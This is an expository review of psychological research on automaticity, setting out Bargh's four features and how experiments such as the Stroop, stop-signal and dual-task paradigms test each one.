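# The four features of automaticity, and which of them nonconscious goal pursuit has

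## What it means to call a mental process automatic

Psychologists call a mental process automatic when it lacks some features of deliberate thought. For example, a practised driver brakes at a red light in the middle of a conversation, and an adult who glances at a shop sign reads it without deciding to. Automatic processes can differ from deliberate ones in four ways: the person may be unaware of them, may not have intended them, may need hardly any attention for them, and may be unable to stop them.

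Cognitive psychologists of the 1970s tended to treat the four features as occurring together. Later experiments showed that a process can have one without another, so calling a process "automatic" doesn't specify which features it has. This ambiguity matters most for ambitious claims. Social psychologists have argued since the 1990s that people can pursue goals without knowing it (nonconscious goal pursuit), and researchers now attribute goals to AI systems as well. The meaning of such a claim depends on which of the four features it includes.

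### Processes and goals

Whole activities such as driving or typing are too large to classify as automatic or not, so Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, uses a smaller unit, the process. A process is a transition from an input to an output, such as from a seen word to a judgement about it, or from a red light to a movement of the foot. Most processes break down into steps with their own inputs and outputs. Psychologists infer these intermediate products rather than observing them directly, and call them representations, meaning states of the mind that stand for something.

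Whether behaviour counts as automatic can depend on the unit being judged. In *Control and Automaticity in Social Life* (1998), the social psychologists Wegner and Bargh imagine someone who keeps up a conversation with a bore while working out a witty remark to impress a person standing nearby. It is unclear whether this person is socialising automatically until the episode is split into parts. Responding to the bore is automatic, or nearly so, and composing the remark is not.

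A goal is a mental representation of a desired state that can cause behaviour directed at that state. The state may be in the world, such as a glass of water within reach, or in the person's own mind, since people can want to carry out or stop a particular mental process. This definition neither requires consciousness nor rules it out, so whether a goal can guide the behaviour of someone who is unaware of it is a question for experiments. Engineers use the word more freely. Wegner and Bargh recount that since the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), people have described simple self-regulating machines in the same terms as human beings, so that a thermostat can have the goal of 72 degrees Fahrenheit.

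### The Stroop task

Reading is the usual laboratory example of an automatic process, and the Stroop task is the usual way to demonstrate it. In this task, a person sees the word "red" in blue ink and has to say "blue", which nearly everyone finds hard.

Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, measured how much a printed word interferes with naming the colour of its ink. The words were colour names printed in red, blue, green, brown or purple ink, never in the colour they named. A hundred students took an average of 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 solid squares and 110.3 seconds to name the inks of 100 conflicting words, an increase of 74 percent. When 70 students read the words aloud instead, they took 2.3 seconds longer per hundred words with conflicting inks than with plain black print, a difference too small to be reliable. In a third experiment,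 several days of practice cut the time needed to name the inks by about a third.

Two processes compete in the Stroop task. Colour naming takes the ink as input and produces a spoken colour name, serving the goal the experimenter has given the participant. Reading takes the printed word as input and produces its meaning and a readiness to say it. Reading serves no goal of the participant's, and participants are told to ignore the word. MacLeod observes in *The Stroop Effect* that they cannot, and that words more relevant to colour interfere more. Stroop attributed the effect to a "habit of calling words". The later textbook account is similar: adults have practised reading so heavily that it runs whether they want it to or not, whereas they seldom have to name colours and must make an effort to do it.

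That account is probably too simple. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Action Field Theory*, reviews evidence that the interference depends on what people are trying to do. In a 1997 experiment by Bauer and Besner, two groups saw the same coloured words and pressed the same two keys. The group that classified the colours showed the usual interference, but the group that only judged whether red was present showed none. So a word does not interfere with every task that involves its colour, even though people who are naming ink colours cannot simply decide to stop the interference.

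### From habit to two modes of processing

Psychologists took the word "automatic" from descriptions of bodily functions. In 1749, the philosopher David Hartley divided motions into automatic ones, such as the heartbeat, and voluntary ones. William James, whose *Principles of Psychology* appeared in 1890, was dismissive of unconscious thought but very interested in habit. In one of his examples, a husband whose wife has sent him upstairs to dress for dinner is thinking about the day's troubles at work, and when the guests arrive he is asleep in his nightclothes. He has undressed in the bedroom and then gone to bed so many times that he does it again while his attention is elsewhere.

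Joseph Jastrow extended the idea from action to thought in 1906. Jastrow held that with practice, the separate steps of a performance fuse into larger units that demand less and less of consciousness, and that as they drop out of awareness, they can drop out of voluntary control too. This account already linked two of the later four features. Learning to type or to play an instrument follows this course, and Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin use both among their introductory examples in *Automatic and Control Processing and Attention*. At first every movement takes effort and attention, and the results are slow and full of mistakes.

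A second line of research examined how much of the world people analyse before they notice it. Donald Broadbent proposed in 1958 that attention works as an early filter, which selects incoming information by physical properties such as its source and blocks the rest. Anne Treisman soon found evidence that the filter was incomplete. Her listeners heard a different passage in each ear and attended to one, but the other occasionally caught their attention because its content fitted what they had been following. Some analysis of meaning must therefore have taken place without attention. Other experiments were showing that attention is slow, limited in scope, and confined to roughly one thing at a time. These limits were too severe for attention to account for ordinary behaviour, so theorists concluded that there had to be a second way of processing information that was fast and largely free of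 them.

The most influential version of this idea came from Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*. Their participants memorised up to four letters or digits and then watched for any of them in a rapid series of 20 displays. In one condition, a character that was a target on one trial was never a distractor on another. In the other, characters switched between these roles from trial to trial. As the number of characters to remember and search increased, performance fell steeply when roles switched but hardly changed when they stayed fixed. Shiffrin and Schneider inferred that people in the switching condition compared items one after another, a controlled search, and that people in the fixed condition had developed automatic detection, in which the target itself draws attention.

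They also observed the change as it happened. Four newcomers practised with one set of nine consonants as targets and another nine as distractors. Over 1,500 trials they went from detecting just over half of the targets to detecting about 90 percent. For roughly the first 600 trials they reported rehearsing the target letters strenuously, and after that they gradually stopped noticing the effort. Then the experimenters swapped the two sets. Performance dropped well below that of complete beginners, and the participants needed about 2,100 trials to regain a level they had first reached in about 900. The group was small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that practice had merely made them better at searching. They had acquired a response to particular letters, which persisted even when it hurt their performance.

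In the theory that Shiffrin and Schneider built on these results, memory is a network of nodes. An automatic process is a sequence of nodes that nearly always becomes active when a certain input arrives in a certain context, without the person having to control or attend to it. A red light, for example, sets off braking in a driver but a different response in a pedestrian. A controlled process is a temporary sequence that the person has to hold together with attention every time. It is slow and leaves little capacity for anything else, but people can set it up immediately in a new situation.

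### Different authors, different criteria

Michael Posner and Charles Snyder had drawn a similar but not identical distinction in 1975. They called a process automatic if it occurs without intention, without conscious awareness, and without interfering with other mental activity. James Neely tested their model two years later. Participants saw a category name, then had to decide whether a string of letters was a word. They knew that "body", for example, would usually be followed by a part of a building. If the string came a quarter of a second later, they were still quicker to recognise "heart" after "body", even though they expected a part of a building. With a longer delay, that expectation made them slower to recognise "heart". Wegner and Bargh take this to mean that people can override the automatic response, but only once they have had time to direct their attention.

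Posner and Snyder did not count a process as automatic if the person intended to carry it out. Shiffrin and Schneider, by contrast, allowed some automatic processes to begin under the person's control, provided that they then ran to completion by themselves. Their own participants, for example, were looking for the targets on purpose. They did not use awareness to distinguish automatic processes from controlled ones either. They expected automatic processes to usually escape notice because of their speed, but they also recognised "veiled" control processes, such as the rapid comparison of items in short-term memory, which need attention but are hard to observe by introspection.

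The disagreement comes from the two lines of research. Researchers who study skills begin with someone who intends to type or drive, and find that the component movements come to need very little attention. Researchers who study perception examine what happens to a stimulus before a person notices it or forms any intention about it. According to Wegner and Bargh, the two groups agreed that conscious processing is aware, intentional, demanding of attention and limited to one thing at a time, but they had no shared account of its opposite. The early models filled this gap by defining automatic processes as the reverse of conscious ones in every respect. Wegner and Bargh attribute this all-or-nothing definition to both the 1977 paper and Posner and Snyder, but the definition fits the 1977 paper poorly, given that paper's account of intention.

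The package definition was convenient for experimenters because, if the features always occur together, a researcher needs to test for only one of them. A researcher who finds that a demanding second task doesn't disturb a judgement has shown that the judgement takes little attention. The researcher may then call it automatic, and readers will assume that it is also unintended and unstoppable. Research on social judgement shows how this assumption can be wrong. Many studies found that people infer a stranger's character, or apply a stereotype, even when their attention is elsewhere. But Wegner and Bargh point out that the participants had explicit instructions to form an impression or make a judgement, so the process was intentional as well as efficient.

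In the Stroop task, slow colour naming is evidence that people fail to keep the word from affecting them. It would be the same mistake to conclude that reading requires no attention or, even less plausibly, that people are unaware of a word they are looking at.

### Bargh's list of four

By the late 1980s several authors, John Bargh among them, were arguing that the features do not stand or fall together. In a 1994 chapter Bargh set out four of them to be examined one at a time, and the list has since become the common reference point in social psychology. An everyday case of each:

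- People can be unaware of a process, as when a shopper reaches for the brand with the familiar name, does not notice the link between familiarity and choice, and puts it down to taste.
- It can be unintentional: a passenger on a bus reads the advertisement opposite without having set out to read anything.
- An efficient process needs little or no attention, which is how a fluent knitter keeps a row going through a television drama.
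- A process is uncontrolled when no goal of stopping or changing it takes effect, and most people know the tune that goes on playing in the head while they try to get rid of it.

Wegner and Bargh use the same four features as a working definition. They count a process as consciously controlled only if it is open to awareness, intentional, effortful and possible to inhibit, and as automatic if it lacks at least one of these features. If each feature is simply present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations, or feature profiles. One is conscious control, and the other fifteen are all automatic in some sense. Treating the features as all-or-nothing is a simplification, since a process can need more or less attention and a person can partly succeed in controlling it. Moors therefore advises authors who call a process automatic to say each time which features they mean.

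## Intention and control: how a process relates to the person's goals

Two of Bargh's four features, lack of intention and lack of control, concern how a process relates to what the person wants. Moors defines both with one formula. A person controls a process when they have a goal about the process, the state that the goal represents comes about, and the goal causes that state.

### Three ingredients, two kinds of goal

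A process is intentional if the person's goal to engage in it causes it. For example, a driver who wants to know how far it is to the next town reads a road sign intentionally if the wish to read it caused the reading. Moors calls this control in the promoting sense. A person can also have the goal to prevent, interrupt or change a process, and if that goal causes the intended effect, Moors calls it control in the counteracting sense. Someone watching a foreign film has this control if they want to stop reading the subtitles and look at the actors' faces, and that wish makes the reading stop. In the list of four features, "unintentional" means that promoting control is missing, and "uncontrolled" means that counteracting control is missing.

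A person can have control over stopping a process without having control over starting it, or the reverse. People rarely yawn on purpose, but they can often stifle a yawn. A tennis player serves on purpose but cannot stop the swing in its last fraction of a second.

Control fails if any one of the ingredients is missing:

| What is missing | Goal to engage in the process | Goal to stop or change the process |
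|---|---|---|
| The goal | A bus passenger reads an advertisement without having set out to read anything | A knitter's hands keep moving, and the knitter has no wish to stop them |
| The desired state | Someone tries to fall asleep and stays awake | Someone tries to get rid of a tune, and it goes on playing in the head |
| The causal link | An actor wants to cry on stage, but the tears come from hay fever | Someone tries to stop hiccuping just when the hiccups were about to end anyway |

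The sleepless person is an odd case because the process never happens, so there is nothing to classify. A process that does happen is therefore unintentional either because the person had no goal to engage in it or because the goal made no difference.

The knitting and the tune are both uncontrolled, since no goal of stopping takes effect. But the knitter could put the needles down at any moment. Only the tune is uncontrollable, meaning that it continues even when the person tries to stop it. Someone who watches a process run on can't tell which kind it is. If participants apply a stereotype when they have no reason to resist it, for example, their behavior doesn't show whether they could have resisted. To find out, an experimenter has to give people the goal of stopping. The experimenter also needs a comparison with people who aren't trying to stop, since the process might have ended without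 any effort, as hiccups can.

Control also comes in degrees, because a person can partly achieve a goal. In the Stroop task, people nearly always name the ink colour instead of reading the word, so they control their final answer, but they don't prevent the word from slowing them down. Whether the task shows a failure of control therefore depends on whether the process in question is the choice of answer or the word's effect on how fast they give it.

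On Moors's view, the features describe the conditions under which a process occurs on a given occasion, not fixed properties of the process. The same process can therefore be intentional at one time and unintentional at another.

### Serving a goal without being intended

An experienced driver on the way to work changes down a gear before a bend. The gear change serves the goal of driving to work and would not have happened without it, but the driver may not have had a separate goal to change gear. The speed of the car and the sight of the bend may have been enough to trigger the movement in someone who was already driving. If so, the gear change is goal-directed but unintentional. A learner probably does think "second gear now" and so changes gear intentionally.

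Anyone who wants to drive also wants, in a loose sense, the steps that driving requires. But a goal, as defined here, is a representation of a desired state, and being at work is a different state from being in second gear. Whether the driver represented the second state is a factual question, which we can't settle by showing that the gear change was useful.

Anderson (2017), in *Controlled information processing, automaticity, and the burden of proof*, argues that cognitive psychologists routinely make this mistake. They demand strong evidence that a process is involuntary. It must respond to something irrelevant to the task, and preferably hurt performance. In a typical experiment, people search for an object of a certain shape while one of the other objects has a conspicuous colour. If the coloured object slows them down, researchers conclude that it drew attention involuntarily. But when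 people's attention goes to the object they are looking for, researchers usually assume it went there voluntarily, simply because this helped with the task. The target might also have drawn attention involuntarily.

Some of Anderson's evidence comes from searches for a particular colour. When people are looking for something red, irrelevant red objects capture their attention, even in places where the target never appears. Similar objects in other colours have no significant effect. The capture depends on the person's goal of finding something red, but the person has no goal of attending to the irrelevant objects.

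A more elaborate demonstration concerns stopping. Anderson and colleagues showed people a row of letters and asked them to report the middle one with a key press, but only if it matched the colour of a cue shown at the start of the trial. The cued colour changed unpredictably, and the neighbouring letters were always irrelevant. When the neighbours were in the cued colour, they had their usual effect, and people responded faster if the neighbours called for the same key as the middle letter. The effect reversed when the neighbours were in the other colour, which meant "do not respond", so that neighbours calling for the same key slowed people down. The most likely explanation is that a letter in the "do not respond" colour suppresses the key press that goes with it. Participants had no goal of suppressing that key press on the slowed trials, since they needed it to report the middle letter.

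Anderson concludes that people may prepare for a task voluntarily and then carry out much of it involuntarily. Once someone has adopted the rule "withhold the response to blue letters", a blue letter starts the withholding without a further act of will. The experiments establish that a process can closely follow a person's current goals, even when those goals change from moment to moment, without the person intending it. They do not establish how much of everyday goal-directed behaviour works like this, because they involve key presses and take place over fractions of a second.

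Involuntary processes can also outlast the goal they once served. Anderson and colleagues found that stimuli that had signalled a reward kept drawing people's attention after the rewards ended, even though the stimuli were inconspicuous and irrelevant to the new task.

### Measuring how quickly people can stop

To test whether people can control a process in the sense of counteracting it, an experimenter has to start the process and then give them a reason to stop it. The stop-signal task does this with simple movements. *Stimulus-Response Conflict Tasks and Their Use in Clinical Psychology* dates an early version to the 1940s. A researcher named Vince had people follow the jumps of a horizontal line with a pointer, and sometimes the line jumped back almost at once. If the second jump came within half a second of the first, people were unexpectedly slow to respond to it.

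In the modern version, a participant might press a left or right key depending on the direction of an arrow. On a minority of trials, a stop signal such as a tone or a cross follows the arrow after a short delay, and the participant must try not to press anything. Researchers can't time a successful stop directly because there is no key press, but *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions and impulsive behaviors* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) explains how to estimate the time it took.

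The estimate is based on a model in which two processes race. The arrow starts a "go" process, the signal starts a "stop" process, and whichever finishes first determines whether the participant responds. If the signal comes *D* milliseconds after the arrow and the stop process takes *S* milliseconds, the stop process finishes *D* + *S* milliseconds after the arrow. The participant responds on trials where the go process would finish before then, and stops on the rest.

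The experimenter adjusts the delay after each stop trial. If the person stops successfully, the signal comes later on the next stop trial, typically by 50 milliseconds, which makes stopping harder. If the person fails, it comes earlier. The delay settles around the value at which people stop half the time. At that value the race is a tie on average, so the stop process must finish at about the time of a typical response. If responses take 500 milliseconds on average and people stop half the time when the signal comes at 300 milliseconds, then stopping takes about 500 − 300 = 200 milliseconds.

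This calculation is common but slightly biased, because occasional very slow responses usually pull the mean response time above the median. If half of a participant's responses take less than 460 milliseconds but the mean is 500, the true stopping time is about 160 milliseconds, not 200. Verbruggen and colleagues therefore recommend using the point in the distribution of response times that matches the proportion of failed stops. If a participant fails to stop on 40 percent of stop trials, the stop process finishes at about the time by which 40 percent of ordinary responses are complete.

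The method works only if the processes of responding and stopping race each other. Participants who suspect that a signal is coming tend to wait for it, which makes stopping look easier than it is. Verbruggen and colleagues advise experimenters to present signals on only a quarter of the trials and to tell participants not to wait. They also advise against estimating a stopping time if the responses that participants fail to stop are slower on average than responses on trials without a signal, because in a race the faster responses should be the ones that escape stopping.

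People sometimes respond even when the stop signal appears together with the arrow, although they should have ample time to stop. On those trials the stop process probably never started. This matters for the definition of control because a failed stop may mean either that the person had the goal of stopping but acted on it too late, or that the goal never became active on that trial. The usual calculations cannot separate these two cases, and they overestimate the stopping time when some stop processes fail to start.

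The race also means that people cannot control a movement up to the last moment. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues studied this limit using movements that people began whenever they liked. A gradual change in brain activity, called the readiness potential, precedes such movements. A computer monitored the participants' brain activity in real time so that it could present stop signals while they were preparing to move. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* reports that participants could still cancel the movement after the readiness potential had begun, but only until about 200 milliseconds before the movement started. After that, they could no longer control it and moved whether they wanted to or not. The limit probably varies from one movement to the next.

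### Typists who stop in the middle of a word

Key presses in a laboratory are hardly automatic, since participants have only just learned them, so stopping them doesn't show that people can also stop an action they have practised for years. Skilled movements seem to rely on motor programs, which the psychologist Keele defined as sets of muscle commands that exist before a sequence begins and can carry it out without feedback from the senses. Someone with a complete program for typing a word needs no further control to finish the word, but as *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* points out, this doesn't mean the person can't interrupt it.

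In 1982 Logan tested this on experienced typists. They typed single words or whole sentences and had to stop as soon as they noticed a stop signal, which was either a tone or a change in the display. Logan wanted to know whether a skilled typist produces a word as one indivisible unit. If so, typists should almost never stop before the last letter, whether the word is long or short. They usually did stop before the last letter, and how often they did so depended strongly on the word's length.

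Logan also counted the letters that the typists typed after the stop signal. If typists have to finish the word, they should type more letters after the signal when the word is long and fewer when the signal comes late. Neither prediction held, with one exception in the experiment with sentences. According to *A new paradigm and computational framework to estimate stop-signal reaction time distributions*, the professional typists were about equally likely to stop at any point, and they took as long to stop after they had begun to type as before. Their keystrokes were about 200 milliseconds apart on average, so a typist who took 200 milliseconds to stop would press only one or two more keys.

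When the typists had the goal of stopping, they stopped almost at once. Many psychologists would still call their keystrokes automatic, because typing words was among the things they had practised most and they presumably had no separate goal for each letter. But when a typist continues undisturbed, the keystrokes are uncontrolled only in the sense that the typist, like the knitter, has no goal of stopping.

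The typing study shows that an action can remain controllable after practice, but not that it always does. Typists are often interrupted at work, and years of interruptions may have made them as good at stopping as at typing. The signals were also easy to notice, and the typists were waiting for them. Practice did not leave detection controllable in Shiffrin and Schneider's study, where participants kept detecting the old target letters after the targets and distractors had changed places.

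### Words that set off stopping

Researchers treat stopping as the deliberate part of the stop-signal task. The participant hears the tone, adopts the goal of stopping, and stops. In *Automaticity of cognitive control*, Verbruggen and Logan (2009) asked whether irrelevant words could influence this control process too.

In their first experiment, twenty students pressed one key for a square and another for a circle, and tried to withhold the response when a tone sounded, which happened on a quarter of the trials. Inside each shape was "GO", "STOP" or the meaningless string "###". The students were told to ignore these, and had no reason to use them, since the words predicted neither the tone nor the correct key. Unlike the words in a Stroop task, which suggest a particular wrong answer, "STOP" does not favour either key. If it slows responses to both shapes, it has probably activated a general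 goal of stopping.

The students took 445 milliseconds to respond when the shape contained "STOP" and 440 when it contained "###". They took 439 milliseconds with "GO", which was not reliably faster than with "###". The words had no reliable effect on how long the students took to stop after a tone.

The second experiment tested whether the effect depends on what people are prepared to do. Sixty students were divided equally among three tasks, with "GO" or "STOP" in every shape:

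| Task | Response time with "GO" | Response time with "STOP" |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to every shape, but stop if a tone sounds | 477 ms | 487 ms |
| Respond to one shape and not to the other | 344 ms | 348 ms |
| Respond to every shape, with no stopping at all | 404 ms | 405 ms |

"STOP" slowed the students only in the two tasks where they sometimes had to withhold a response, and in the task with one "go" shape the difference was borderline. General speed can't explain the pattern, because the students who never had to stop were neither the fastest nor the slowest group. Nor can the words' appearance, because they looked the same in all three tasks.

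In the third experiment, the strings served as the stop signals. Another twenty students had to withhold their response whenever anything appeared inside the shape, even the word "GO". They needed 232 milliseconds to stop when it was "GO", and 219 when it was "###" or "STOP". In a separate test they detected all three equally quickly, so they were not slower to stop for "GO" because it was harder to see.

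The words' influence was unintentional by the three-ingredient definition, because the students had no goal of using the words' meaning to decide whether to respond. In the first two experiments it was also uncontrolled, because the students tried to ignore the words and did not fully succeed. The students could see the words, but other experimenters have found similar effects with stop signals that people do not consciously see. Verbruggen and Logan conclude that automaticity and control are not opposites, because a process that controls behaviour can start automatically.

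The effects are small, between 4 and 13 milliseconds, although in the stop-signal tasks they were consistent across participants. The instructions determined whether students responded, and the words only slowed them slightly. In the first two experiments, students failed to respond on at most half a percent of the trials that called for a response, whatever the word. "STOP" affected only people who already had stopping as a goal, which conflicts with earlier work by Bargh and colleagues, who had concluded that a cue can prime a goal without any such preparation.

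It remains puzzling that conflicting words slowed people down but matching words did not speed them up. Verbruggen and Logan explain this with a model in which evidence for a goal builds up at a steady rate until it reaches a threshold. Lowering the rate adds more time than raising it by the same amount saves, just as a driver loses more time by slowing down by 10 kilometres an hour than they would gain by speeding up by 10. This is true, but the difference is negligible for effects this small. If "STOP" lengthens a 440-millisecond response by 5 milliseconds, an equal change of rate in the other direction should shorten it by 4.9, but the observed gain was 1. For stopping, conflicting words added 13 milliseconds, so matching words should have saved nearly 12, but they saved none. Either matching words change the rate less than conflicting ones do, or the model is incomplete.

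### Interference that people know about and do not want

Participants in these experiments knew that the words were there and that they should ignore them. Yamaguchi reviews many other tasks in which people know about a feature they should ignore. In one, people might press a left key for a red light and a right key for a green one. The light's position is irrelevant, but people respond more slowly when it appears on the side opposite the correct key, a pattern psychologists call the Simon effect. As with Stroop interference, the irrelevant feature interferes even when people know it is harmful.

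A 1983 experiment by McClain adds to the evidence that such interference depends on the task. Participants heard the word "high" or "low" in a high or low voice. When they had to say whether the voice was high or low, a conflicting word interfered, as in the Stroop task. When they had to hum the pitch instead, the word no longer interfered. When they had to hum a pitch that matched the meaning of the word, the pitch of the voice interfered with their response to the word. Yamaguchi infers that neither feature is automatic in itself. A feature interferes to the extent that it fits the kind of response the person is set to make, which depends on the task the person has adopted.

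People can also weaken some of these influences. Given enough time, Neely's participants overrode the connection between "body" and "heart" with an expectation they had learned in the experiment. The Simon effect changes with the instructions and with how often the light and the correct key are on opposite sides. People are also usually better at suppressing conflicting information if the previous trial contained it.

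Not all of this is control in Moors's sense, however, because control requires the person's goal of reducing the influence to cause the reduction. Neely's result comes closest, since the participants had an explicit expectation that took effect only after a delay. The improvement after a conflicting trial is less convincing. Anderson cites an experiment by Cona and colleagues, who detected signs of this improvement in the participants' motor system even when neither trial called for a response. That suggests the person's goal doesn't cause the adjustment, even though the adjustment brings about the desired state.

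Yamaguchi sees a paradox in interference that depends on people's intentions and yet resists them. Distinguishing between two goals resolves much of this paradox. Someone doing the Stroop task aims to name the ink colors and also to keep the words from interfering. Bauer and Besner's experiment suggests that the first goal helps produce the interference. The second goal does not remove it. The word's influence is therefore unintentional and largely uncontrolled, even though it depends on a goal the person consciously holds.

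## Efficiency: how much attention a process needs

A process is efficient if it needs little or none of a person's limited attention. Most drivers can follow a familiar road while talking to a passenger, but many stop talking when they reverse into a tight parking space. The printed word in a Stroop task affects people even when they don't want to read it, but reading it may still require attention.

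### Amount, direction and speed

Efficiency is a matter of degree and is separate from speed, which Moors defines by how much time a process takes. Shiffrin and Schneider recognised that comparing items in short-term memory needs attention, even though it is rapid. A sunny morning may lift someone's mood over several hours without taking any of their attention.

Moors also distinguishes the amount of attention from its direction. Someone waiting for a friend at a station directs attention to the faces near the exit, but may still have plenty left for a phone call. Directing attention takes some capacity, though possibly not much. A process can therefore depend on where attention is directed but need little of it.

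Shiffrin and Schneider used a simple measure of how much attention a process needs, the effect of adding items to a search. People often find a certain colour, size or orientation just as quickly among many objects as among few, which Moors takes as evidence that they process these properties efficiently.

### The dual-task method

Most tests of efficiency use a second task to take up people's attention. Researchers measure an effect first when people have nothing else to do, and again while they do something demanding, such as remembering a long number. Then they test whether the effect has shrunk.

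Suppose psychologists want to know whether people need attention to register the expression on a face. Participants classify words as pleasant or unpleasant, and a smiling or frowning face appears beside each word. They are slower when the face conflicts with the word. The numbers in this table are invented, and the last two rows show two possible results of adding the second task:

| Condition | Matching face | Conflicting face | Effect of the face |
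|---|---|---|---|
| No second task | 600 ms | 650 ms | 50 ms |
| Remembering digits, result A | 720 ms | 770 ms | 50 ms |
| Remembering digits, result B | 720 ms | 730 ms | 10 ms |

In both results the digits slow people by at least 80 milliseconds, which suggests that classifying words takes attention. Only the last column is evidence about the faces. In result A, the face has its full effect despite the digits, so registering the expression needs little of the capacity that the digits take up. In result B, the effect is four fifths smaller, so registering the expression is not efficient.

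The second task has to be hard enough, and people have to do it. If they neglect the digits, the face may still have an effect even though that effect depends on attention, so careful researchers check how well people remember the digits. They also need a precise estimate of the effect. If the effect under load could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 80 milliseconds, an average of 50 doesn't rule out that it has shrunk by half.

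The second task may also use a different kind of capacity from the process being tested. Hartsuiker and Moors, in *On the automaticity of language processing*, describe patients who understand sentences well despite severe limits on their working memory, the small store that holds information in use. Some researchers conclude that understanding sentences uses a separate store. If so, a person could remember digits and understand a sentence at the same time, even if understanding the sentence takes a lot of capacity.

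A load doesn't always weaken an effect that depends on attention, either. Nilli Lavie and colleagues found in 2004 that irrelevant letters interfered more when people also had to remember digits, probably because keeping distractions out takes capacity. An instruction can be a load too. In an experiment that Hartsuiker and Moors describe, speakers could see a large heart and a small one, while their listener could see only the large one. The speakers often said "the big heart", which revealed that there was another. When the experimenters told them to conceal the hidden object, they revealed it more often.

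If a second task disrupts one process less than another, the less disrupted process may need less attention, or its stimulus may have been brighter, more familiar or more expected. Hartsuiker and Moors argue that these factors can compensate for one another, as when a brighter stimulus has the same influence as a dimmer one shown for longer. They consider comparisons of how much attention processes need uninformative unless everything else is equal.

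### Stroop interference depends on attention

A variant of the Stroop task tests whether unintended reading is efficient. A coloured bar appears in the middle of the screen with a colour word, such as "red", above or below it. People name the colour of the bar, and they are quicker if the word matches that colour and slower if it conflicts.

In *Tests of the automaticity of reading*, Kahneman and Chajczyk (1983) sometimes added a second word unrelated to colour. This reduced the effect of the colour word by about half, which shouldn't happen if people read colour words without needing attention. A row of X's also reduced the effect somewhat. Kahneman and Chajczyk proposed that only one word at a time can capture attention, and that each word is equally likely to do so. If the colour word changes response time by 60 milliseconds when it captures attention and has no effect when it doesn't,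 the average effect with two words will be 30 milliseconds.

Francolini and Egeth found a similar dependence on attention in 1980 with a counting task. People saw a mixture of red and black characters and had to say how many were red. Red digits that conflicted with the answer, such as three red 2s, slowed them down, but conflicting black digits did not. The participants had no reason to read any of the digits, yet the ones they were attending to still interfered.

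In both experiments the interference was unintentional, yet it weakened or disappeared when attention went elsewhere. So showing that a process is unintentional does not show that it is efficient. Besner, Stolz and Boutilier (1997), in *The Stroop effect and the myth of automaticity*, drew attention away from the whole word by colouring only one letter, which also reduced or removed the interference.

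Some psychologists have argued that people recognise words without attention. *Stroop dilution but not word-processing dilution* summarises their main evidence, which is that a colour word interferes even when it is in a different place from the colour and people have to direct their attention away from it. Lachter, Forster and Ruthruff replied in 2004 that attention may slip to the word anyway. An object that appears suddenly can attract attention within a tenth of a second, and most of these experiments gave people enough time for that.

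Psychologists also disagree about why a neutral word weakens the interference. In 2005, Roberts and Besner placed a white colour word above or below either a coloured bar or a coloured neutral word. The colour word had an effect of 54 milliseconds with the bar but 4 with the neutral word. Replacing the bar with strings of digits or symbols did not reduce the effect, so they suggested that people have a limited capacity for processing letters in particular. Cho, Lien and Proctor proposed instead that people take longer to name the colour of a word than of a bar, which leaves attention less chance to move to the colour word. On either account, people need attention to read the colour word.

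How much attention reading needs is less certain. If interference depends on whether attention lands on the word, reading might need only a little attention, provided it is in the right place. The experiments rule out the strongest claim, that skilled readers process every word in view whatever they are attending to. Lowery and McDonald (2023) therefore describe reading as "not a fully automatic process" and ask where it falls on a continuum. MacLeod (1991), in *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, had already reviewed some 400 studies and found that neither the automaticity nor the speed of reading could account for the results.

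### How practice makes a process efficient

Practice usually reduces the attention a task needs, and there are two main explanations of how. Logan proposed in 1988 that people stop computing the answer and start remembering it. A child who works out 6 × 7 by adding sixes has to keep track of the running total and how many sixes are left, whereas an adult just remembers 42. Remembering takes a single step, with no intermediate results to hold in mind, so it leaves more attention for other things.

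Logan tested this with an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. People judged whether statements such as "A + 2 = C" were true, where the number is how many letters to move along the alphabet. At first, each extra letter added several hundred milliseconds to the response time, as expected if people were counting. After long practice, the number of letters hardly affected response time. When Logan introduced new letters, people had to count again, which suggests that they had learned particular answers rather than become much better at counting.

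In Logan's theory, every solution leaves a separate trace in memory. When the problem comes up again, the traces race each other and a fresh computation of the answer, and the first to finish provides the answer. More traces make it more likely that one of them will be fast, but with diminishing returns. The lowest roll in a set of dice follows the same pattern, averaging 3.5 with one die, about 2.5 with two, and about 1.2 with ten. The theory's prediction matches the usual course of practice, in which people improve rapidly at first and then more and more slowly.

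The rival explanation is that people keep doing the same computation but become faster at it. In John R. Anderson's theory of skill, practice builds and strengthens rules that link a condition to an action, until people can go through the steps while holding little in mind. If that is right, people should also improve on new problems that use the same procedure.

Practice can both speed up a general procedure and build memory for particular cases. In the 1970s Paul Kolers had students read page after page of inverted text, and they became much faster even on new pages, which they could not have remembered. More than a year later, they still read the old pages slightly faster than new ones. Memory for particular cases probably matters most when the same few problems recur, while a faster procedure probably matters most when the problems vary. Logan also holds that the features of automaticity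 change at different rates during practice, so we can't infer changes in the other features from a gain in efficiency.

If efficiency can come from memory, long practice may not always be necessary. Logan and Klapp found in 1991 that people who memorised a few alphabet sums by rote needed only a single session to reach the point that others reach through long practice.

### Planning a response in advance

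The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people can produce something like a habit with one conscious decision. An ordinary goal states only what a person wants, such as "I want to eat less meat". An implementation intention, Gollwitzer's term for a certain kind of plan, adds a situation and a response, such as "If the waiter asks for my order, I will ask for the vegetarian dish." Gollwitzer and Bargh, in *Automaticity in Goal Pursuit*, claim that when the situation arises, the planned response starts immediately, needs little attention, and requires no further conscious intention. Bieleke (2018), in *More than planned*, repeats these claims and adds that the response is hard to control.

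Such a response is intentional by the three-ingredient definition, because the diner adopted the goal of asking for the vegetarian dish and that goal helps cause the request. Under the theory, the diner does not have to decide again when the waiter arrives.

There is some direct evidence that planned responses start early. *Implementation Intentions and Effective Goal Pursuit* (Gollwitzer and Brandstatter, 1997) describes an experiment in which people had to argue against someone making racist remarks. Those who had planned at which moments to respond spoke up sooner than those who only had the goal of arguing back. But the participants had nothing else to think about, so the experiment did not test efficiency.

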